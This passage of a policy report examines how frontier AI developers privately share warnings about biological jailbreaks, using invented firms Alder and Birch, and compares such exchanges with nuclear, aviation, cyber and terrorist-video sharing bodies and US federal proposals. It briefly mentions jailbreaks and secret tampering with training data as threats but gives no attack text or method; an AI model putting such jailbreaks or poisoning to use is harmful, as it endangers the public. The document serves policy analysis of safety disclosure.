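Large developers must also have an internal process for anonymous reports. Birch would have to update the employee every month on its investigation and inform its officers and directors, except any the employee had accused, at least every quarter. Birch's board would so probably hear about the delay before September. Staying anonymous could be difficult, though, because few people at Birch would have known about Alder's message.

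Courts would see the evidence much later. If someone used Birch's model in an attack, victims could sue for negligence, and Alder's message would be strong evidence that Birch could have foreseen the harm. Victims would first have to learn that the attacker had used Birch's model, perhaps from a police investigation. A judge can usually order a company to produce documents despite a confidentiality contract, while limiting who may read the dangerous parts. Victims could not sue under SB 53's reporting rules, which only the attorney general can enforce.

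Birch might make the repair sooner if it could face such a lawsuit, but its lawyers might also ask Alder for less detail next time.

### Promises in the companies' own frameworks

Laws seldom require disclosure before harm occurs, so early disclosure depends largely on what companies have promised in their safety frameworks. In a December 2025 study for the non-profit SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues rated the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best practice among its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could have scored much higher by adopting practices already in use.

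Each score covers a whole framework, and promises to inform governments or other developers are only one part of it, so the score gives little idea of how firmly a company has promised to warn anyone. The assessment also covers written commitments rather than behaviour, and a company may do more than it has promised.

Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, who might notice a serious warning that had gone unanswered for months. The median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was also zero, though Anthropic scored 75%. Stelling and colleagues found that it was often unclear who had the final say on risky decisions. If that were true at Birch, its managers could postpone the repair without anyone having clearly approved the risk.

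Vague promises also make SB 53 harder to enforce. The law lets California fine a large developer for violating its own framework, but a framework full of phrases such as "as appropriate" is hard to violate. A company that promised to fix every confirmed biological jailbreak within 30 days would give the state a clear rule to enforce against it, while its competitors could avoid that risk by promising less.

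### Whether a shared warning should trigger a report

The Frontier Model Forum argues in its May brief that governments should design sharing and reporting separately. It expects companies to "rationally limit what they share" if taking part in an exchange can trigger a duty to report. It also fears that broad definitions of reportable incidents would make serious ones harder to find among trivial ones, and that short deadlines would force companies to report before they understood what had happened. It adds that an agency that receives reports may not have the staff to act on them.

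Suppose the law required every company that sent or received a serious biological warning to notify an agency within 72 hours. One message from Alder to five competitors could then produce six government files about a weakness in a product on sale. Alder's lawyers might advise it to send a vaguer message, or to repair its own model without warning anyone. Birch would then never learn about the jailbreak, and its customers would be no safer than they are now.

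The opposite worry is that rivals can share dangerous knowledge without any regulator learning of it. Each incident law requires a company to report on its own models, usually after harm has occurred. If all six member firms knew that a common training method left their models open to the same virology jailbreak, none would have to tell California or New York, and the published list of permitted uses does not include warning an agency.

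Sharing may even remove an existing check. A company that discovers a competitor's weakness independently is free to publish or report it, but one that first learns of it through the Forum is bound by confidentiality and may have the same weakness in its own product.

The Forum describes how a developer might voluntarily brief a government agency about a new capability, a threat model or early red-teaming results. Such briefings would be useful when the company wants help, but Birch's managers have strong reason not to mention their delay in one.

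Which side is right depends on how often firms ignore warnings and how much less they would share under a reporting duty. Suppose firms send 20 serious warnings a year, each to one recipient, and recipients act on 14 of them, or 70%. Suppose also that a reporting duty would raise that rate to 95%. If firms then sent 15 warnings, recipients would still act on about 14, so the duty would make little difference to repairs. If firms sent only 10, recipients would act on 9 or 10, and the public would be worse off. But if recipients had been acting on only 8 of the original 20, the duty would be worthwhile even if sharing fell by half. The Forum has not published how often warnings are ignored or how much sharing would fall, so its argument is plausible but untested.

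This calculation leaves out the value of the report to the government, which could warn companies outside the Forum or order an independent test. It also leaves out the risk of an agency's collection of biological jailbreaks leaking.

The Forum's argument is strongest for the company that sends a warning, but the delay here was by Birch, which received one. A narrower rule could treat the two companies differently. The law could leave Alder free to share without notifying anyone else, while requiring Birch to record when it received the warning, what its tests showed and what it decided. Birch would have to report only if it confirmed a serious weakness in a public model and did not fix it within, say, 60 days. In this case the report would be due in May, four months before the planned repair.

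Such a rule would still discourage some sharing, because every sender also receives warnings and might prefer a more private channel. Birch could also avoid the 60-day deadline by not testing the jailbreak, so the rule would need a deadline for testing too. But the report would describe Birch's model and need not include Alder's name or the text of the jailbreak, which would remove much of Alder's reason to withhold the warning.

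In 2024, Kolt and colleagues proposed that governments and independent experts also receive such findings. Their conditions for the government bodies included good information security, technical skill and the legal authority to act, and they suggested that biosecurity agencies might be better recipients for biological findings than a general AI office. The new state offices have some legal authority, but they will need time to build the expertise to judge a virology jailbreak.

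### A standards body run by the companies

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, that might fill part of this gap. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that the three were working on common standards, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body's rules would cover how developers test a model before launch, how they report safety incidents and who qualifies as an outside auditor, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). By early December there was no public sign that it had launched.

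An incident standard could cover what state law misses by requiring the new body's members to disclose any serious biological warning that they had confirmed but not fixed. The body's certified auditors could check members' records. The body would need the power to punish a member that refused to comply, but the companies have not set out its enforcement powers.

The companies modelled the plan on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms on the industry's behalf. The comparison makes the plan look stronger than it is, because a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA, and most brokers must belong to it by law. The three AI companies had first wanted federal oversight too, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. Without federal oversight, the companies that wrote the standards would also decide how strictly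 to apply them.

Membership is also unsettled. According to 李, the planners do not expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or many open-weight developers, although the standards might later apply to models that pass a capability threshold. Some people in the industry fear a new barrier to entry, especially for open-weight developers, who might have little say in the rules. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another such body would solve much, because companies and policymakers sometimes create new institutions in response to public concern.

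More than 25 organisations from the political left and right made a similar complaint, though about the White House's unpublished review framework rather than the Forum's channel. In a September letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, they asked the government to publish the framework, arguing that secrecy helps the largest companies and leaves everyone else uninformed. Stan reports that smaller and open-source developers had largely missed the preview.

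The complaint applies only partly to the Forum. It applies to the 2025 agreement's unpublished terms, since secret rules give an advantage to whoever has read them. It applies less to the biological findings, because there is a good safety reason not to send a working jailbreak to every small developer that asks.

Even so, a small developer may have the same weakness as Birch and never hear about it. If someone used its model in an attack, the developer would face the same incident laws as the six member firms, but without the warning they received. An agency that knew about the jailbreak could tell the small developer that a particular kind of biology test was urgent, without sharing the jailbreak's text or naming Alder. No law currently requires Alder, Birch or the Forum to tell an agency about the jailbreak before someone is hurt.

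## What private safety exchanges in other industries show

Companies in other industries were confidentially telling competitors about dangerous failures before AI developers did. The Frontier Model Forum cites aviation and nuclear power as industries with lessons for AI, and both have much better safety records than they had fifty years ago. But in both, a regulator can stop a company from operating, and companies must report many near misses to it regardless of what they tell one another. Two other exchanges, for cyber threats and terrorist videos, have no such regulator and are more like the Forum's channel, but there is much less evidence that they work.

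### Nuclear power

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. American utilities responded by creating the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to find badly run plants and help their owners improve them. By the end of 1980, every utility running or building a nuclear plant had joined.

A nuclear plant that has a failure, such as a stuck safety valve, reports it to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO's engineers pick out the failures that could happen elsewhere and send every plant an analysis, with recommendations if the problem is serious. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other utilities inspects each plant and checks whether it has followed the recommendations. INPO then grades the plant. The utilities' chief executives learn one another's grades, and the industry's insurer considers them when it sets premiums,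 but the public never sees them.

A manager who ignores a warning therefore has to explain why to the next inspection team, and then to a chief executive whose peers will hear about it. This pressure can take years to work. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees describes how INPO repeatedly criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, shut the plant after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the plant's owner a blunt letter about its management, and the owner's top executives soon left.

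NRC staff can read INPO's inspection reports at the plants, and INPO has given the agency analyses of failures on condition that it keep them confidential. A campaign group sued for those analyses, and in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992) a federal appeals court let the agency withhold them, partly because companies might otherwise stop volunteering information.

*Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) studied whether nuclear plants became safer by estimating the risk that a shutdown would be unplanned. It covered 47 plants from 1976 to 1991 and 5,349 periods of operation between a restart and the next shutdown. Most unplanned shutdowns begin with an emergency stop, which strains equipment and makes a serious accident more likely. The raw figures work out to about 10 unplanned shutdowns per year of reactor operation in 1976–79, 7.5 in 1980–85 and 4 in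 1986–91. Those due to operator error fell from about 1.4 a year to 0.3.

After allowing for differences such as the time since refuelling, David and colleagues found that most of the decline came after 1985, mainly at plants that had started with a high risk. Most other plants did not improve significantly. This pattern is consistent with bad plants learning from good ones, but plants with unusually bad records also tend to improve by chance.

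The study cannot separate INPO's effect from the NRC's. Since the accident, the NRC had inspected plants more closely, demanded more detailed reports and kept several plants shut for years. Every plant belonged to INPO, so there were no non-members to compare them with. David and colleagues describe the safety efforts as led by the NRC. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), published by the industry's trade body, NEI, credits utilities, the NRC and INPO for later improvements.

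Critics object that people living near a plant can't learn its grade. INPO's defenders reply that managers speak frankly because nobody will publish what they say, and that the NRC does its own inspections and publishes the results. That is a good reply, but it depends on the NRC. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a presidential commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling. The commission's co-chair, Bill Reilly, wanted one "very strongly backed by a regulatory authority", according to Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010).

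### Aviation

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for passing the warning to other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a confidential reporting system in 1976. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers send reports to NASA because they might not trust the FAA, which can punish them. NASA's analysts remove identifying details, alert the FAA and others to urgent hazards, and add reports to a public database. Someone who reports an unintentional rule violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

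Since 2007 airlines have also pooled information through the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme. They contribute flight-recorder data and employees' safety reports, which the non-profit MITRE holds. An airline can compare its rate of unstable landing approaches, for example, with the industry's, but it can't look up a competitor's. The FAA receives findings without the airlines' names and generally may not use the data to punish anyone.

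MITRE cannot penalise an airline that ignores an unfavourable comparison with other airlines. But the FAA requires airlines to run a formal system for finding and reducing hazards, and it can order a repair or ground an aircraft. An airline that knows about a hazard and does nothing may therefore break a rule before anyone is hurt.

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a joint group of industry and government, reported an 83% fall in the risk of death on US commercial flights in the decade to 2008. The figure is a before-and-after comparison, and airlines also adopted better terrain-warning equipment over the same period. The programme for pooling safety data began only in 2007, so it can't explain most of the fall, though older reporting systems may have contributed.

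The Transportation Department's inspector general complained in 2013 that FAA inspectors had limited access to the pooled data. The usual reply is that airlines would contribute less if inspectors could search it. The Frontier Model Forum describes the same trade-off, and the airlines' willingness to contribute so much data suggests that this protection encourages sharing.

Another weakness is that even an industry with a strong regulator and a mature exchange can collect a warning thousands of times without acting on it. In January 2025, an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Two months later, the National Transportation Safety Board reported that existing records showed 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when a helicopter and a commercial aircraft had come close to each other near the airport. In 85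 of them, the two were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

### Cyber threats

In 1998 the Clinton administration encouraged industries that run essential services to create information sharing and analysis centres, or ISACs. Banks formed the first in 1999, and the electricity, health care and water industries now have them too. A bank that receives an email carrying malicious software can send its centre the sender's address and a digital fingerprint of the file, anonymously if it prefers. The centre's analysts check the report, add what they know and send it to other members, which can then block the same attack.

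Many centres label what they send with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of handling rules maintained by FIRST, an international association of security teams. The sender chooses the label, and a recipient who wants to share more widely than it allows has to ask the sender first.

| Label | Who may receive the information |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the individuals to whom the sender discloses it |
| Amber and strict | People in the recipient's organisation who need it |
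| Amber | The same people, plus clients who need it to protect themselves |
| Green | The wider security community, but not through public channels |
| Clear | Anyone |

The labels would suit reports of biological jailbreaks well. Alder, the invented developer from earlier examples, could mark the text of its jailbreak "amber and strict" so that only the safety staff who need it at Birch, its competitor, may use it. It could mark a general warning "green" so that Birch could alert a small developer outside the Forum. The labels would settle in advance when a recipient may pass a warning on, which the Forum's published terms leave unclear. The labels aren't a contract, though, and they wouldn't stop a dishonest recipient.

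Regulators don't automatically receive what members tell their centre. The electricity centre's parent organisation, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, also enforces security standards for the power grid, but it keeps the centre apart from its enforcement staff so that a utility can report an attack without supplying evidence against itself. An AI agency could receive warnings under a similar separation if companies trusted it.

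An information-sharing centre usually can't punish a member for ignoring a warning, though a bank that ignores one may have to explain why to its regulator. There is also no good evidence on how many attacks the centres prevent. Companies that join are probably more careful than those that don't, so comparing the two groups would exaggerate the benefit of joining.

*Helping Hands* (Bouwman and colleagues, 2022) examines a volunteer group of more than 4,000 members that shared information about online threats during the COVID-19 pandemic. The group mostly collected warnings that were already available elsewhere. Existing detection services already covered 58.4% of the web domains on its blocklist when it listed them, but only 25.1% of those related to COVID-19. The group therefore added most on the new, specialised threat it had formed to address. This is mildly encouraging for a channel about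 AI and biology, though the study did not measure whether anyone avoided an attack.

Participation can also fall sharply. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2024 that participants in a federal programme for automatically exchanging cyber threat data had fallen from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022. Sharing of threat indicators fell by 93%, largely because one federal agency stopped contributing. The Forum's channel has only six members, so sharing there could fall just as sharply if one active firm lost interest.

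### Terrorist videos

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2017. Its members share a database of "hashes", which are digital fingerprints of images and videos. When one company finds a terrorist video, it computes a fingerprint, labels it and adds it to the database. Another company can compare the fingerprint with its users' uploads and find copies without receiving the video. Each company decides under its own rules whether to remove a match.

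GIFCT became a separate non-profit after a gunman livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019. Facebook said it removed 1.5 million copies of the video in 24 hours, blocking more than 1.2 million of them before anyone could see them. It also shared fingerprints of more than 800 edited versions with other members. These figures show that the companies could act quickly on a known video, but not how many additional copies each company caught because of the shared fingerprints. Nobody appears to have measured whether the database reduces violence.

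A GIFCT member can ignore a match without any automatic penalty. Governments sit on an advisory committee but can't search the database. Some countries' laws on removing terrorist content apply to a company whether or not it belongs to GIFCT.

The legal scholar Evelyn Douek warned in *The Rise of Content Cartels* (2020) that such arrangements let a few large companies set rules for everyone without outside checks. If one company labels a news report or evidence of a war crime as terrorism, others may remove it too. GIFCT replies that members make their own decisions and that it has limited what the database covers, originally to groups on a United Nations sanctions list. It also commissioned a human rights assessment, published in 2021. But a small platform with few reviewers may remove every match, so leaving decisions to members doesn't fully solve the problem. If AI developers shared the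 names of suspicious users, one company's mistake could spread to others in the same way.

### What could carry over to AI

The last row of this table relies on what the Forum has published about its channel.

| Exchange | Who checks that members act on warnings? | Who can force a member to act? | What could a leak do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Its inspection teams | The NRC | Mostly embarrass a utility |
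| US aviation data | Airlines, under FAA supervision | The FAA | Mostly embarrass an airline |
| ISACs | Usually nobody at the centre | Depends on the industry | Warn attackers that defenders have noticed them |
| GIFCT | Nobody | Nobody, apart from separate national laws | Help people alter videos to avoid detection |
| The Forum's channel | Nobody, as far as is publicly known | No licensing regulator | Give attackers working jailbreaks |

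INPO's follow-up is probably the feature most worth copying. Developers update some AI models almost weekly (Ball, 2025, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*), so an inspection every two years would be far too slow. But jailbreaks are easier to check than power plants. With the members' permission, a trusted tester could try each reported jailbreak on all six firms' public models after 60 days and tell each chief executive which ones still worked. Birch's managers would then have to explain their delay long before the planned repair. The test would not cover unreleased models or show why Birch had delayed.

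This would cost money. By 1985 INPO had more than 400 employees and an annual budget of $44 million, according to David and colleagues, compared with the Forum's operating revenue of $3 million. But the Forum has far fewer members to check, and they can easily afford to pay more.

Pressure from other companies is harder to copy. Peach Bottom's managers withstood years of criticism until the NRC intervened, but AI developers don't need a licence, so no American agency can withdraw one. Most nuclear utilities in the 1980s were also local monopolies and lost few customers by helping one another, whereas AI developers compete directly. Airlines also compete directly and still share safety information, but they do so under a regulator that can ground any of them.

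Removing names hides the source of a report less well in a small group. When dozens of airlines contribute, a finding can be hard to trace to one of them, but if one of six AI developers describes an unusual filter, the other five may easily guess whose it is.

Developers could share less of the hazardous material by exchanging fingerprints, but fingerprints suit videos better than jailbreaks. A gunman's video remains recognisable after someone crops it, whereas a user can reword a jailbreak completely. Fingerprints could detect exact or nearly exact copies, which would help against people who paste in text they found online. The recipient has to understand how a jailbreak works to stop new versions of it.

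Nuclear power and aviation, which the Forum cites, also only partly support its views on reporting. Telling INPO about a failure does not oblige a nuclear plant to tell the NRC, and the Forum recommends the same separation for AI. The Forum also prefers voluntary channels for near misses, but both industries also require some reports. Plants must notify the NRC of most emergency stops within hours, even if nobody is hurt, and airlines must report certain equipment failures.

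### Proposals for an AI sharing centre

Several proposals would include the government in the exchange. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank ways of making AI more secure. Sharing information and incidents ranked second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. Some contributors work for companies that sell AI security services, but they would gain more directly from other items on the list, such as audits.

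*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) proposes a centre through which frontier developers and national security agencies would exchange intelligence. Banerjee and Aarne are mainly concerned that someone might secretly tamper with a model, for example by planting harmful material in its training data. Ball argues that antitrust risk means developers need to share through a third party, and suggests either the government or a private body that the government oversees. The Forum already acts as a third party, but its members govern it, and no public agency supervises it.

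In July 2025, the White House called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) led by the Department of Homeland Security. Under the plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the center would share "AI-security threat information and intelligence" across critical infrastructure, such as banks, hospitals and power companies. The plan also asks federal agencies to tell companies about known AI vulnerabilities.

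In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), said that a draft plan for the AI-ISAC was still under government review and had no completion date. According to Cybersecurity Dive, he wanted to get the design right so that industry would not feel it needed "a separate, parallel group". The Forum's members had signed their own agreement eleven months earlier. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that the centre had opened.

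In June, the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directed government agencies to form a voluntary clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities within 30 days. The White House (2026) launched it in July under the name Gold Eagle and said it had already begun to receive and rank vulnerabilities. AI developers and companies that run essential services can use it to avoid duplicating searches and to coordinate repairs. The group includes developers of open-source AI models, though the White House cyber director did not name them, according to *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (Claims Journal, 2026).

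Gold Eagle mainly collects flaws that AI models find in other software, such as a hospital's records system, while the Forum's members exchange flaws in the models themselves. Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches GOLD EAGLE AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) noted that the launch announcement left unclear how companies would join and how the programme would protect sensitive information. In August, experts told Geller for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) that the government had promised too much, although the programme could help organisations decide which flaws to fix first.

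It is also unsettled who would lead a wider exchange. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a report that recommended CISA as the lead agency for an AI sector. But by November, CISA was missing from public discussions of the White House's new AI task force (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*). On 12 November the task force discussed standards for AI developers and ways to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks (EconoTimes, 2026, *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting*). Federal plans also rely heavily on the expiring 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information, according to the think tank CNAS (2026).

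None of these federal channels clearly covers biology. The Action Plan puts the AI-ISAC under cybersecurity and discusses biosecurity separately. A biological jailbreak might qualify as an AI vulnerability, but the results of an uplift study would be a poor fit. The June executive order names only software vulnerabilities as the clearinghouse's subject. The order's voluntary review of new models also depends on their cyber abilities, so a model dangerous only in biology would not qualify.

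The Action Plan proposes one biological exchange, in which companies that make DNA to order would share data to help identify fraudulent or malicious customers. This is useful because each company sees only its own orders. The Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* discusses it as a way to deal with customers who split an order between companies. The plan doesn't connect this exchange with the AI-ISAC. An AI developer may notice someone asking alarming questions, and a DNA company may later receive a suspicious order from the same person, but neither proposed exchange would clearly let the two companies compare what they know.
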